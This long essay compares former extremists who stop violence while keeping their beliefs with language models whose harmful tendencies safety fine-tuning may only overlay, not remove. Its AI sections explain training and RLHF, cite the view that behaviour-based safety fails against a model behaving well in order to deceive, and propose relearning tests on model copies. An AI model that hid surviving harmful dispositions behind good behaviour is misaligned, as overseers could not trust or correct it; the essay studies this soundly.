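# Stopping harmful behaviour and changing underlying beliefs: leaving extremism and retraining AI models

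## The difference between stopping an action and giving up a belief

Disengagement from terrorism means ceasing to take part in political violence, while deradicalisation means giving up the beliefs that justified it. Researchers distinguish the two because people often do one without the other. A similar question has come up in artificial intelligence about whether retraining a language model to stop behaving harmfully removes the earlier tendency or only keeps it from showing.

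Patrick Magee, a well-documented human case, belonged for 27 years to the Irish Republican Army (IRA), which fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland. He planted the bomb that killed five people at the Grand Hotel in Brighton in 1984, and left prison in 1999 under the Good Friday Agreement, the 1998 peace settlement. In November 2000 he met Jo Berry, whose father, the MP Sir Anthony Berry, died in the explosion. In *Dr. Patrick Magee*, an undated statement on the Building Bridges for Peace website, Magee counts more than 100 meetings with her since then. He went to the first one to justify the armed struggle, but her willingness to listen disarmed him. He came to think that he had dehumanised his enemies, just as he had accused them of dehumanising his own side. He nevertheless kept his political justification for the violence. The Independent, reporting his first interview after his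 release, described his regret for the five deaths as "qualified". *Bomber saying violence wrong 'would make life easier'* (McCambridge, 2024) reports that, forty years after the bombing, Berry was still saying her life would be easier if he called the violence wrong.

Magee changed in many ways, including in how he saw the people he had attacked and in his hopes for constitutional politics. But he still believes that armed struggle was legitimate because republicans had no other option. A person can hold that view and live peacefully for as long as other options exist.

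### How Horgan and Bjørgo drew the line

The psychologist John Horgan, who has interviewed former members of more than a dozen extremist movements, drew the distinction early, in *Deradicalization or Disengagement?* (2008). He divided involvement into becoming a terrorist, being one and disengaging, and argued that knowing the causes of one phase may be no help in understanding the next. He also separated psychological disengagement, such as disillusionment or a change of priorities, from physical disengagement, which outsiders can observe. Physical disengagement includes being arrested, expelled or ordered to do a different job, as well as having one role gradually displaced by another. A member can disengage physically without leaving the movement. For example, a member who marries and wants less risk may move to a supporting role, such as digging the hole in which someone else will later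 place a roadside bomb.

This breadth largely explains why Horgan held that disengagement rarely implies deradicalisation. Arrest and reassignment do not work by changing beliefs, so there is little reason to expect beliefs to change as a result. Almost everyone Horgan interviewed between 2006 and 2008 had disengaged, but he could not describe any of them as deradicalised, even though some had left on bitter terms. Some had left only for a while and then gone back. *Walking Away*, the Wilson Center's summary of a talk by Horgan, reports that the study covered 29 former terrorists and 23 supporters and relatives. This is a small group of people who agreed to talk. *Turning away from terrorism* (Altier, Thoroughgood and Horgan, 2014) warns that such people may differ from those who stay silent, and may use their accounts to justify themselves or to pursue political goals. The interviews show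 that people can leave very different movements and keep their beliefs, but not how often this happens.

Horgan and the Norwegian researcher Tore Bjørgo then challenged the assumption that values change first and behaviour follows. In *Leaving Terrorism Behind* (Bjørgo and Horgan, 2008), they observed that some people join an extremist group for other reasons and adopt its views once inside. Some lose those views because they have left, as they adjust their values to a new way of living. Others reject the group and its violence but keep its view of society. These observations are in slight tension with Horgan's statement, made the same year, that no evidence suggested disengagement may result in deradicalisation. The two positions are compatible if leaving sometimes weakens belief but does not do so reliably.

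Horgan's later formal definitions are less helpful than the distinction itself. *Rehabilitating the Terrorists?* (Horgan and Braddock, 2010) defines disengagement as a change of role or function that usually brings less participation in violence, and deradicalisation as a reduction in commitment and involvement to the point where the person is no longer at risk of violence. By this definition, a deradicalised person cannot return to violence, so the question of whether belief affects return is settled before anyone collects data. Altier and colleagues leave the question open with shorter definitions, in which disengagement is the end of terrorist behaviour and deradicalisation is the end of belief in a violent extremist ideology.

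### Violence with and without belief

If belief and violence can vary separately, four combinations are possible, and each has real people in it.

Some people who commit violence also believe in the ideology that justifies it. HumAngle, a news outlet that documented the lives of former insurgents in Nigeria from November 2025 to May 2026, describes Goni, who joined the jihadist group Boko Haram as a teenager. His religious teacher had gone from urging faith to urging violence, and the boys he taught sincerely believed that killing those who rejected their ideology was the clearest path to paradise.

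Others take part without believing. *The ABC Model* (McCauley, 2020) lists reasons for joining that have little to do with politics, including love for someone already in the group, a personal grievance and escape from loneliness. In *Interview with Dr. John Horgan*, Horgan says that some people join for excitement or company, and that some of them grow more ideological the longer they stay. *A Guide to Deradicalisation & Disengagement Programming* (2023), from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, describes participants in violence who never sympathised with its objectives or identified with the people around them. Such a person can disengage but has no doctrine to give up, so a cleric or counsellor who argues theology with him is disputing beliefs he never held.

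A believer who is not violent may be a former member, like Magee, or someone who has never acted at all. McCauley estimates that 99 percent of people with extreme ideas never move to extreme action. Dr al-Balawi, a Jordanian, is one of his examples of someone who did. For months he only praised jihad and suicide bombing on the internet. Then Jordanian intelligence officers forced him to go to Pakistan and seek out the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri. Militants he met there offered him a bomb vest, and he killed several CIA officers at Khost in Afghanistan. He wrote that he would have been ashamed to refuse the vest. McCauley takes the case to show that means and opportunity can themselves give someone a motive.

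Some people give up both the action and the belief. *Walking away* (Horgan, Altier and colleagues, 2016) tells the story of "Sarah", a former violent right-wing extremist in the United States, based on a long interview with her. She had feared that she was hardwired to be racist. According to *The Psychologist*, by the time of the study that fear had subsided and she had found a new social role speaking for tolerance.

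The fourfold scheme is coarse because belief and action both come in degrees. McCauley and his colleagues grade opinion from neutrality, through sympathy with a cause and justification of violence, to a felt duty to join in. They grade action from inertia, through legal activism and illegal acts, to attacks on civilians. On the opinion scale, Magee seems to still justify a past campaign but feel no present duty to fight, a distinction that is lost if we say only that he "still believes".

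### What the other terms measure

Researchers have not kept to these distinctions. In *The We in Me*, Raets (2017) found that they used "deradicalisation" for changes in attitudes, values or beliefs, for the whole process of leaving, and even for efforts to prevent radicalisation. Governments also use other terms. A radical preacher in Lebanon told Horgan that he preferred "reforming", because "deradicalisation" was an insult if there was nothing wrong with being radical. Horgan and Braddock compared five national programmes commonly described as deradicalisation and found that Northern Ireland's, an early-release scheme for prisoners, did not require any change of belief. They proposed calling all five risk-reduction initiatives.

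Three further terms describe different outcomes afterwards. Desistance, a term from criminology, means staying away from crime over the long term, and Raets adopts a definition that emphasises keeping this up despite obstacles and frustrations. Reengagement is a return to terrorist activity, whether or not the authorities find out. Recidivism is a new recorded offence, usually a reconviction. Recidivism figures therefore miss a released prisoner who goes back to hiding weapons and is never caught, but include one who is convicted of burglary and has not returned to terrorism. Officials who claim success seldom specify which outcome they mean. In Yemen, where clerics debated doctrine with imprisoned militants, Horgan and Braddock could not establish whether the judge in charge counted graduates who went to fight in Iraq as failures.

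The terms "disengagement" and "deradicalisation" reflect a practical disagreement about which change to aim for. Those who favour disengagement argue that violence is the actual problem. Andrew Silke, in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Disengagement or Deradicalization*, adds that recent British experience suggests the vast majority of disengagement happens without a prison deradicalisation programme. Raets reports that the other camp fears militants who have changed only their behaviour may resume their old behaviour once circumstances change. CREST treats disengagement as the goal but counts a change of attitude as one of several routes to it. The part of this dispute that also applies to AI models is the fear about changing circumstances.

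### How a language model gets its behaviour

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The probabilities the function returns for a given text depend on its weights, which are numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the parts after it. A large model has billions of weights. They start as random values, and training adjusts them.

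Pretraining is the first and largest stage. Developers run the network over an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code. At each position the network gives a probability *p* to the actual next token, and the training program computes a loss, −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is close to one and grows as *p* falls. The program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that would lower the loss. After trillions of tokens the network can continue almost any kind of text. The collection will normally contain both extremist pamphlets and rebuttals of them, and predicting either well lowers the loss.

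Fine-tuning applies much the same procedure to a far smaller set of chosen examples, such as requests paired with good answers or dangerous requests paired with refusals. It starts from the pretrained weights rather than random ones, so the new examples modify what the network has already learned.

Training from human feedback commonly comes next. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and to give any answer a score *r*. The developers then let the language model produce answers and adjust its weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. In a common version they maximise the average of

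*r* − β log(π / π₀),

where π is the probability that the model now gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage began, and β sets the penalty for drifting away from the earlier model. The penalty is there to stop the training from exploiting errors in the reward model. It also holds the new model close to the old one. Both terms depend only on which answers the model gives and how probable they are, so the formula offers no reward for dismantling whatever used to produce the bad answers once they have stopped appearing.

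In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the computations inside neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. They describe a gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. They judge that safety measures based only on behaviour are not robust against a model that behaves well in order to deceive.

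### Dispositions, overlay and replacement

People disagree about whether language models have beliefs, but the comparison with people requires only the idea of a disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions. A glass sitting untouched on a shelf is fragile because it would break if someone dropped it. Similarly, a model has a disposition if it would probably produce a certain kind of output for some class of inputs, even if no one has tried those inputs yet.

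Knowing a doctrine differs from being disposed to act on it. A historian of the IRA may be able to state the case for armed struggle as well as Magee can, without any tendency to act on it. Similarly, a model that can summarise an extremist pamphlet for a content moderator knows the doctrine, but it also has a disposition if it falls into the pamphlet's reasoning when someone asks for advice about a neighbour. People who leave a movement still remember what it taught, and a model that could not recognise extremist argument would be worse at refusing to produce it. Surviving knowledge alone is therefore weak evidence that a change was superficial. In people, belief lies somewhere between knowledge and disposition, as with al-Balawi, who believed for months before he had the occasion to act.

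Suppose a model once answered a harmful request but refuses it after safety fine-tuning. The fine-tuning may have added an overlay, meaning new learning that controls the behaviour while the old disposition remains stored and could take over again if something weakened or bypassed the control. Or it may have replaced the old disposition, leaving nothing to reactivate. The same two possibilities exist for a former extremist who no longer reacts with hostility to a group he used to hate. Both produce the same behaviour in ordinary circumstances, so more observation in those circumstances will not tell them apart.

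We can test whether a belief has been replaced or only overlaid by comparing how readily the old response returns with how readily it would arise in a person or model that never had it. Let *n* be the amount of pressure needed to bring the response back, counted in training examples for a model or, much more roughly, in months of contact with old comrades for a person. Let *m* be the amount needed to produce the same response for the first time in a suitable newcomer. If the belief was only overlaid, *n* should be clearly smaller than *m*; if it was replaced, the two should be about equal. The return of a response under enough pressure is therefore weak evidence of overlay, since enough pressure might have produced it in anyone.

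The fair comparison for a former member is a newcomer who knows the doctrine equally well but has never acted on it, because someone who already knows a doctrine may adopt it faster than someone who has never heard of it. Researchers can come close to this comparison with models. They can take two copies of the same pretrained network, train a harmful disposition into one and then out again, leave the other without it, and put both under identical pressure. Even if both respond equally, the result covers only the kind of pressure applied, and a different prompt or set of training examples might still bring the old response back sooner in the first copy. People can't be copied, so the nearest substitute is a person of similar background who never joined, but whatever kept that person from joining before may also make them slower to join now.

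## How people leave violent groups while keeping their beliefs

People usually leave a violent group because life inside it has become hard to bear, often at a time when they have somewhere else to go. They can leave for these reasons without changing their minds about the cause. Altier (2021), in *Violent Extremist Disengagement & Reintegration*, draws on a model that psychologists first tested on romantic relationships. In this model, whether someone leaves a role depends on how satisfying it is, how much they have invested in it and what alternatives they have. Years of service and friendships inside the group are investments that can keep a dissatisfied member there. Belief in the cause can make membership more satisfying and make a job or a family look less attractive, but a member who still believes may leave if the other influences shift far enough.

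### From the first doubts to the break

The first doubts are often about the group rather than its doctrine. Kurzwelly (2026), in *The Resilience of Radicalism*, describes a Pakistani Islamist who had trained in Afghanistan and was committed to the struggle for Kashmir. While ill with fever in a mountain camp, he found that his fellow fighters treated him with contempt and mistreated captured Muslims. Such doubts can leave a person's ideals intact, because the person faults the group for failing to live up to them. The doubts can also spread to the ideals. A Greek neo-Nazi began to deradicalise after seeing his comrades take and sell drugs, which violated his ideal of bodily purity.

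Researchers call bad experiences inside the group push factors. They include disillusionment with comrades, unmet expectations, disagreement with the group's strategy, the strain of living in hiding, inability to cope with violence, burnout and loss of faith in the ideology. Several may affect the same person. Peace Science Digest, which summarises academic research, reports that activists who left al-Muhajiroun, a British Islamist network, most often objected to its confrontational activism. Some had come to see it as harming their own communities. Others fell out with leaders, partly because one leader kept changing his interpretation of scripture. Many were burnt out and had watched old friends outside the network get ahead in their careers.

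Pull factors are attractions outside the group, such as a job, a course of study, marriage, family loyalties, friendly contact with moderates, money or an amnesty. Many compete for a member's time and loyalty without contradicting the member's beliefs. CREST's *A systematic review of post-2017 research on disengagement and deradicalisation* finds that becoming a parent may stop someone taking part in violence without moving them away from the ideology.

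A member can feel both kinds of pressure and still stay. The CREST review, which analysed 29 studies in depth, concludes that disillusioned members may not leave unless they also see a safe and permanent way out. Some members fear violence from their former comrades if they leave, and that threat can later force them back. Offers of help work only if they come from someone the member trusts, such as a relative. Altier adds that disillusioned members remain trapped if they have no work, friends or family outside the group, and that they cannot build these ties if the community refuses to take them back.

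Members do not always choose to leave. Dalgaard-Nielsen counts death, imprisonment and expulsion as involuntary exits, and sorts voluntary leavers into three clusters: those who doubt the ideology, those disappointed with the group or its leaders, and those with practical reasons such as exhaustion or missing their families. Imprisonment can also lead members to leave willingly. CREST's reviewers found that it often helps people disengage because it separates them from the group and gives them time to reflect and access to rehabilitation programmes.

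### How often loss of faith is the reason

In *Why they leave* (2017), Altier, Boyle, Shortland and colleagues tried to count the reasons people leave terrorist groups. According to Peace Science Digest's *Reasons for Leaving Terrorist Organizations*, they read 87 English-language autobiographies, written between 1912 and 2011, by people whose roles in left-wing, right-wing, nationalist and religious groups ranged from lookout to bomb-maker. They divided each life into sustained periods of involvement and sustained periods away, so one author could account for several exits. This gave them 185 periods of engagement and 170 of disengagement.

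They then separated voluntary from involuntary exits, and individual departures from those in which a whole group stopped. They focused mainly on individuals who had chosen to leave, recording which push and pull factors each author had experienced beforehand and which the author said had contributed to the decision. Involuntary exits served as a comparison. If members arrested by the police had been just as burnt out as those who chose to leave, burnout would be a common feature of membership and would not explain why some people leave.

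Push factors were more common reasons for leaving than pull factors, such as a job or a marriage. People who left most often cited disillusionment with the group's strategy or actions, disagreements with leaders or other members, dissatisfaction with their daily tasks, and burnout. Fear of becoming a victim of violence was among the least cited reasons. The researchers found no significant relationship between pull factors and the decision to leave, although pull factors mattered in some cases, more often among people who were less committed to the ideology when they left. It is unclear from the data whether weak commitment made these people more open to a job or a marriage, or whether the job or marriage weakened their commitment.

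The best-known figure comes from Altier and Boyle's *The London Bridge knife attacker was a bad risk for release* (2019), an article for general readers. It reports that only 16 percent of decisions to leave happened because the person had lost faith in the ideology. Peace Science Digest, summarising the same research, reports that lost faith played a role in 29 percent of decisions, which is still a minority. The most likely explanation is that the lower figure counts only cases where lost faith was a main reason and the higher one counts any contribution, but neither article explains the difference.

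Neither figure shows how many people still believed in the ideology when they left. Someone who left after a quarrel with a commander may have stopped believing years earlier or never have believed at all. The study is good evidence that people can leave without first giving up the ideology, but weaker evidence about what they believed afterwards.

The autobiographies also have limits. They were written in hindsight, and most militants never write a book, let alone one in English. Writers who still believe have a reason to blame the leaders rather than the cause, which would lower the count for lost faith, while those who want to warn others have a reason to describe a conversion, which would raise it. GNET (2020), a research network on extremism and technology, observes that terrorists act partly on the stories they imagine others will tell about them, so they may start shaping the story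 long before they write it. Altier, Horgan and Thoroughgood (2012) defend autobiographies because researchers can rarely find militants willing to take part, and even more rarely a representative sample, and because a memoir usually covers a whole life. Copeland, in *Telling stories of terrorism*, argues that such accounts are more than after-the-fact persuasion and can show how militants understand the world. Both arguments support using the books to learn which reasons occur and roughly how they rank, but give less support to a precise percentage.

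### How a belief survives contrary evidence

Members of extremist groups encounter facts and people that contradict their beliefs, but many keep believing. Kurzwelly, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, explains this through cognitive dissonance, the discomfort a person feels when beliefs, values or actions conflict. Giving up the belief is one way to end the discomfort, and Kurzwelly wanted to know what people do instead. He interviewed 15 former extremists in seven countries, for 90 minutes to six hours each, and analysed 15 shorter interviews from a University of Oslo project.

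One strategy is to add or adapt beliefs to accommodate a fact that contradicts them. David Saavedra spent more than twenty years in Spanish neo-Nazi organisations and took a job in the army. There he noticed that soldiers he considered racially inferior were more honourable and hard-working than his white comrades. He decided that they must be partly white and that their white genes explained their good conduct, so he took his friendly contact with them as evidence for his theory of race.

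A person can also change how important the conflicting belief is. Salma, who followed a strict form of Salafi Islam, missed cycling, which her community forbade for women. She concluded that the ban was cultural rather than doctrinal, so she could cycle without feeling that she had disobeyed God. She later saw this decision as an early step towards leaving. Kurzwelly doubts that Salma counts as an extremist, since she never endorsed violence.

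Luis, a Peruvian migrant who had begun to fight people he thought were being racist, gave up violence after seeing its consequences. A bar fight left him unconscious with a dislocated shoulder, and he came to see violence as a danger to himself. He stopped entirely after a later confrontation left another young man visibly traumatised. Kurzwelly reports a change in Luis's view of violence but gives no sign that he minded racism any less.

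Another strategy is to blame the discomfort on something else. A friend named Miguel made David promise to read a book by Karl Marx. David did not find the evil text that neo-Nazi literature had described, and decided he must be too stupid to understand the book. This protected his leaders' reputation but lowered his self-respect.

The last strategy is to make a sacrifice. David fell in love with a woman he regarded as mixed-race, and struggled for months with the conflict between his feelings and his beliefs. He eventually gave her up to prove himself a worthy National Socialist. His love for her might have drawn him out of the movement, but giving her up left him more committed to it.

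Contact with the supposed enemy sometimes leads extremists to question their beliefs and leave their group. Joanna, a teenage neo-Nazi from a small Polish town, visited a relative in England and met people of non-European origin at a party. One young man of South Asian origin struck her as so intelligent and eloquent that she began to question her beliefs, and within several weeks of returning home she cut all ties with her group. The change was easier because she was away from her comrades during the visit, her tattoos were covered, and she still had a family and other friends whose good opinion did not depend on her being a Nazi. None of Kurzwelly's other interviewees changed so quickly.

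The effect of an experience also depends on how much of the ideology it touches and whether it recurs. Dominik, a Polish nationalist, had harassed people and destroyed property displaying the rainbow flag. He dropped his hostility to homosexuality after a close relative came out to him and he attended university lectures on the subject. He considers himself deradicalised, but he still marches with his nationalist group and campaigns against migrants. David, a Spaniard, mistook some rowdy drunks in Munich for migrants, then discovered that they were Spanish too. This troubled him for several days, but it was a single incident and he went back to his routine.

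The memory came back to David years later, when he had other doubts as well. By then he felt unwell among his comrades but could not imagine life outside the movement, and he came close to suicide. Miguel eventually told him to seek professional help or lose the friendship, and David went into therapy. Kurzwelly takes the case as a warning against attacking someone's worldview without giving them a safe way to leave it.

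These interviews show how people can protect a belief, but not how often each strategy succeeds. Everyone in the examples had disengaged or deradicalised at least in part, and Kurzwelly acknowledges that people who never leave may respond differently or use the same strategies more effectively. Three of the five examples here also come from one man looking back on a life he now rejects.

### Two Spanish jihadists

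*When Terrorist Disengagement Processes Are Consistent with Previous Violent Radicalization* (Reinares and Vicente, 2023) compares a man who left for ideological reasons with one who left for other reasons. Both cases come from a project that interviewed about 36 convicted jihadists in Spanish prisons. The two men, whom the researchers call Hassan and Omar, were born in the 1980s in Melilla and Ceuta, Spain's two cities on the North African coast, to families of Moroccan origin.

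Hassan joined a non-violent Salafist group in 2006, but its members could not answer his questions and he disliked their submission to Saudi Arabia. In 2009 a group of al-Qaeda supporters won him over to jihadism in a debate that lasted all night. He translated texts for them and ran a blog called Sharia4Spain. About three years later he noticed that the schools of Islamic law contradicted one another, and a university course on ancient religions led him to read the Quran as a historian would. By the time the war in Syria was drawing other European jihadists to fight, he no longer wanted to be involved.

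But Hassan did not leave at once. He had cut himself off from his friends and his mother, and he spent his days hiding in a library because he did not know how to leave the group. His wife, whom the group had chosen for him, reported him to the mosque, and its members expelled him in 2013. He had lost the belief while he was still a member. The police arrested him the following year for his earlier involvement, and court records support the key details of his story.

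Omar's childhood friends brought him into jihadism. They were going to fight in Syria, and he joined the cell in Ceuta that recruited and trained them. Several died in Syria. In 2013 the police arrested Omar and other members of the cell, and a court sentenced him to ten years. He was still radicalised two years into his imprisonment, when the group was divided and weak. A year later he asked to join a programme for jihadist prisoners, saying he wanted to be closer to his family and finish school. A former leader of the cell later smuggled letters to him urging prisoners to treat jail as a pause in the struggle, but there is no record that Omar answered.

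A prison psychologist suggested that Omar write a letter of apology. He did, but in his account of it he says, "I repent, although I shouldn't". He regretted missing his children's childhood, but thought he owed no one an apology because he had not shed blood. Kurzwelly's review of dissonance experiments suggests that such a letter may change little, because people revise their attitudes more when they believe they have freely chosen to speak against them, and outside pressure often produces no inner change. Omar's account is unreliable in places. He admitted only to taking calls from Syria and commenting on videos, but the court files show that he prepared recruits and monitored their journeys.

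Reinares and Vicente conclude that people may leave for reasons that mirror their reasons for joining, if their motives stay stable. Hassan joined for answers and left when the answers failed. Omar joined through his friends and disengaged after that circle broke up. The argument fits Hassan well, but Omar lost his friends, his freedom and his family life in the same police operation, so it is hard to say which loss led him to disengage. The researchers chose the two men for their contrast and present the study as a way to build a theory, not to test one.

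### When a whole group renounces violence

Sometimes an organisation's leaders decide to stop fighting and take most of their members with them. Altier writes that this often happens after a peace settlement, when entire groups agree to disarm, break up their command structure and return to civilian life. A member can follow such an order without having felt any doubt. He also keeps his friends and has less to fear from his comrades, so he faces fewer of the usual barriers to leaving. This may help explain why *Returning to the Fight* (Altier, Boyle and Horgan, 2019) found relatively high rates of return to terrorism except after collective, voluntary exits.

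The leaders may give up very little doctrine. In a July 2005 statement, the IRA's leadership ordered its units to dump their arms and pursue their aims only by peaceful means. It also repeated its view that the armed struggle had been entirely legitimate, which is close to what Magee still believes.

Egypt's Islamic Group fought the Egyptian state through much of the 1990s, and in July 1997 its imprisoned leaders called for an end to attacks. That November gunmen from the group killed 58 foreign tourists and four Egyptians at Luxor, and the organisation as a whole did not adopt the ceasefire until 1999. In 2002 the imprisoned leaders went further and published a series of books correcting their own doctrine. They argued that jihad was a means and not an end, that the revolt had done Muslims more harm than good, and that religious law forbade the killing of tourists and other civilians. They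 also toured the prisons to persuade their followers.

They gave up the beliefs that had justified their own campaign, but did not renounce its goal of a state governed by Islamic law, or the right of Muslims to fight a foreign occupier. The government released thousands of the group's imprisoned members as the revision went on, so followers had a strong reason to agree with the new doctrine whether or not it convinced them. After President Hosni Mubarak fell in 2011, the group founded a party and sought Islamic law through elections.

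## What former members retain and what brings it back

Some people who leave a violent movement and reject its beliefs find that its reactions still come back. An insult comes to mind in an argument, or an old song brings back pride. Unlike Magee, who still defends his view of the armed struggle, these people are often ashamed of what returns and try to stop it. Researchers call these unwanted thoughts, feelings and habits the residual of a rejected identity. The most detailed evidence comes from former white supremacists in the United States, and related work covers people who have left cults and ordinary religions.

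### Former white supremacists

*Addicted to Hate* (Simi, Blee and colleagues, 2017) is based on life-history interviews with 89 former members of the Ku Klux Klan, neo-Nazi groups, racist skinhead groups or Christian Identity, a racist religious movement. The 68 men and 21 women had spent three to 21 years in white supremacism. Sixty-nine reported a history of violent offending, and 39 had been to prison.

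There is no list of former white supremacists to sample from, and many hide their past because they fear reprisals, prosecution or losing their jobs. The researchers therefore used snowball sampling, in which each interviewee suggests others. They started several chains of referrals in different places, so only a few interviewees knew one another. Each interview began with the person's childhood and lasted from four hours to more than eight.

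Of the 89, 74 described leaving as substantially difficult, and 15 said it had not been that hard. Thirty-five explicitly called hate a form of addiction. Sixty-two reported urges to return to it or some kind of relapse, but this figure combines people who felt an urge with people who acted on one.

These people had sincerely changed their views. None of them still identified with white power or belonged to an organised hate group, and some had left more than ten years earlier. One man had married an African American woman. The researchers stress that these people had not just moved from strong extremism to a milder kind. Someone pretending to have changed would also have had little reason to volunteer in an interview that a swastika still gave him goose bumps.

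Carter, who had lived on a paramilitary compound, said he took less than two years to learn to hate and nine years to unlearn it. His group held daily Bible studies that gave scripture a racist meaning. For years after he left, he did not pick up a Bible, because he no longer accepted the group's interpretation but could not read it any other way.

### Flashes and relapses

Simi and colleagues distinguish two types of residual. In the first, momentary flashes, a reminder of the old life brings back thoughts, feelings or bodily reactions without leading to any unwanted act. Teddy, a former skinhead, gets goose bumps when a swastika appears in a war film, even when the Germans are losing. Alicia had not listened to white-power music for many years, but fragments of the songs still came into her head.

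Music came up repeatedly. Brent, the man who had married an African American woman, said he could not stop listening to neo-Nazi rock, although he rejected the lyrics. His case is weaker evidence than Teddy's, because many people enjoy the songs of their youth regardless of the words. Melanie, a former member of the American Nazi Party, said that if she listened to white-power music she would be back in her old mindset within a week. Turning someone with no such past into a Nazi would surely take longer, so if she is right, her old disposition was still stored. But nobody has tested her prediction.

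The second type is situational relapse, in which the old behaviour returns for a short time. Bonnie relapsed after buying food for her son at a drive-through restaurant and finding that some of it was missing. She went back inside to complain. By her account the employee, whom she took to be Mexican, accused her of trying to get free food, ignored her and refused to give her own name. Bonnie asked for the manager and was told there wasn't one. She became so angry that she later could not remember everything she said. She used an ethnic slur, told the woman to get out of her country, said "White power" and gave a Nazi salute as she walked out.

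The slogan and the salute are harder to explain without Bonnie's past than the anger or the slur, which bad service might also have provoked in someone who had never joined a racist group. She had no wish to promote the movement, and nothing in the restaurant reminded her of it in the way a swastika reminds Teddy. She was angry with someone her old ideology had taught her to despise, and she expressed that anger in the movement's words and gestures. Afterwards she was overcome with shame, and she told the interviewers that she never left the house without covering the swastika tattoo on her foot. She had left the movement only recently and had found little else to base her self-respect on, which the researchers believe puts people at greater risk of relapse. The outburst was a reactivation of the old response, but it was not reengagement, because she did not go back to the movement.

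Jackson had been out for more than 15 years and had become involved in civil rights activism when he heard that his daughter was seeing a man who was partly Hispanic. He forbade it, saying there was a "bloodline" to protect, and made her cry. About half an hour later he realised what he had done and was appalled. Even after all that time, his first reaction was much like Bonnie's, but he went on to question it and she apparently did not. Simi and colleagues suggest that time and his new politics helped him, though two cases are too few to separate those influences from differences in temperament.

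Some former members try to stop the reaction before they act on it. Darren drives a truck in New Mexico, where he says most of the other truck drivers are Mexican. When one of them cuts him off, he starts to assume that the man has no licence and is in the country illegally. He then tells himself that the driver may just be having a bad day, and that he himself is "not that guy anymore". Teddy, another former member, prays. Simi and colleagues call this self-talk and report mixed results. Darren's account closely fits the idea of an overlay, since the old response still starts and he has to stop it each time. Theories of memory and attitude offer several explanations of how a reaction can outlast the belief behind it.

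The researchers acknowledge most of the study's limits. People were describing events from memory, sometimes decades later. A snowball sample does not represent all former members, so the proportion who struggled cannot be applied to everyone who leaves. Those who left easily may have lost touch with the networks through which the researchers found people. The interviewees may also have called hate an addiction because medical language is familiar and makes them seem less responsible. Simi and colleagues reply that clinicians also assess addiction partly by asking people about their urges, and they propose brain-imaging studies. Whether "addiction" is the right word matters less here than whether the reactions were unwanted and came from the old identity. The interviews are good evidence that the reactions were unwanted, but weaker evidence that they came from the old identity, because the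 study included no one who had never belonged to such a group.

### Floating in former cult members

In the 1970s, Margaret Singer, a psychologist who had studied coercive persuasion, and a colleague ran discussion groups for about 100 former members of groups such as the Unification Church, the Hare Krishna movement and the Children of God. The participants' average age was 23. *Coming Out of the Cults* (Singer, 1979) reports that many of them slipped back into the trance-like state they had known as members, which they called "floating". While it lasted, they felt lethargic and seemed to hear fragments of the group's sermons.

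Singer attributed the state to the groups' practices. Recruits chanted while half awake, meditated for hours and sat through long, repetitive lectures. Some slept wearing headsets that played sermons. After they left, stress, conflict, low spirits or significant words could bring the state back. Later clinical writers added tiredness, hunger, songs and smells such as incense.

Ira had a master's degree in business and had spent two years listening to tapes during the day and through a headset at night. Weeks after leaving the group, he would forget where he was and hear the leader telling him that he would always come back. Once he slapped his face to make it stop. Jack, a former graduate student, went to see his dissertation adviser, who wrote some ideas on the board. The adviser then handed him the chalk and asked him to outline his own. Jack took "outline" as a literal command and drew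 a line around the professor's words.

Something like a belief returned in Ira's episode, but in Jack's it was a habit of obeying without thinking about what he had been asked to do. Singer found the same habit in people who were not in a trance. One woman got up in the middle of the night and drove about 65 miles to help a near stranger move stolen goods because he had sounded authoritative on the telephone. A person may therefore reject a group's doctrine and still keep a way of responding that was never mentioned in it.

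The group's vocabulary could also set off floating. When someone in a discussion talked at length in abstract cult jargon, others in the room began to drift too. One woman said that she "couldn't keep centered" at work. When Singer pressed her for specifics, she said that a photocopier had jammed and she had been ashamed to ask for help. Singer recommended plain, concrete language to control the episodes. They were most frequent just after people left the group but could continue for two years in some, usually those who had been severely depressed or otherwise unwell before they joined.

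All of this rests on clinical reports. Singer had no comparison group of people who had never joined a cult, or of former members who had not come to her for help. Later psychologists used standard tests but had similar trouble finding a fair sample. Martin, Langone and colleagues (1992) tested 111 former members at a residential treatment centre and 13 at an educational conference on cults. Both groups showed high levels of distress, but everyone in them had sought out organisations concerned with the harm cults do.

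Singer's groups were also unusual in that about 75 percent of the participants had left through conservatorships, court orders that gave a family temporary control over an adult relative. Most had met deprogrammers while leaving.

### The dispute over deprogramming

Deprogramming began in the early 1970s. *Religious Movements*, a review of sociological research (Barker, 1986), defines it as kidnapping members of new religions and holding them against their will until they renounce their faith. Some deprogrammers, however, used little or no force. The best-known deprogrammer was Ted Patrick, whom parents in North America began to hire in 1971. According to *The History of Credibility Attacks Against Former Cult Members* (Kent and Swanson, 2017), he tried to make the change last by having people sign a statement denouncing the group and, if possible, repeat it at a press conference.

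In 1975 the parents of Linda Epstein, a 19-year-old Hare Krishna devotee, tricked her into a hotel room where Patrick and his associates were waiting. After three nights she signed a prepared statement saying that the movement had controlled her mind so completely that she would have killed her parents if ordered to. The statement also asked the authorities to remove her if she ever went back, whatever she might say at the time. She rejoined that December and said that she had signed under duress and that the statement had never reflected her true feelings.

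If Epstein was telling the truth, she had never changed her mind, so her return to the group was not a relapse. Her behaviour alone could not show this, because someone who rejected a belief and later regained it would also have renounced the group and then returned. Kent and Swanson accept that she may have signed under coercion, but warn against concluding that every statement made after a deprogramming is false.

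Many sociologists of new religions argued more broadly that former members had learned from deprogrammers and anti-cult groups to see their past as brainwashing, and that the deprogramming itself had caused much of their distress. Two of these sociologists, Lewis and Bromley (1987), titled a paper *The cult withdrawal syndrome: A case of misattribution of cause?*

Trudy Solomon provided early evidence for this view in 1981. She argued that the anti-cult movement shaped what former members thought of their old groups, even when they had not chosen contact with it. Lewis (1986), in *Reconstructing the "Cult" Experience*, repeated the test in a survey of 154 former members of controversial religions. The more exposure they had to the movement, the more likely they were to hold negative, stereotyped views of their former group. Barker reports that several other studies found people who left voluntarily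 considerably less condemning than those who had been deprogrammed.

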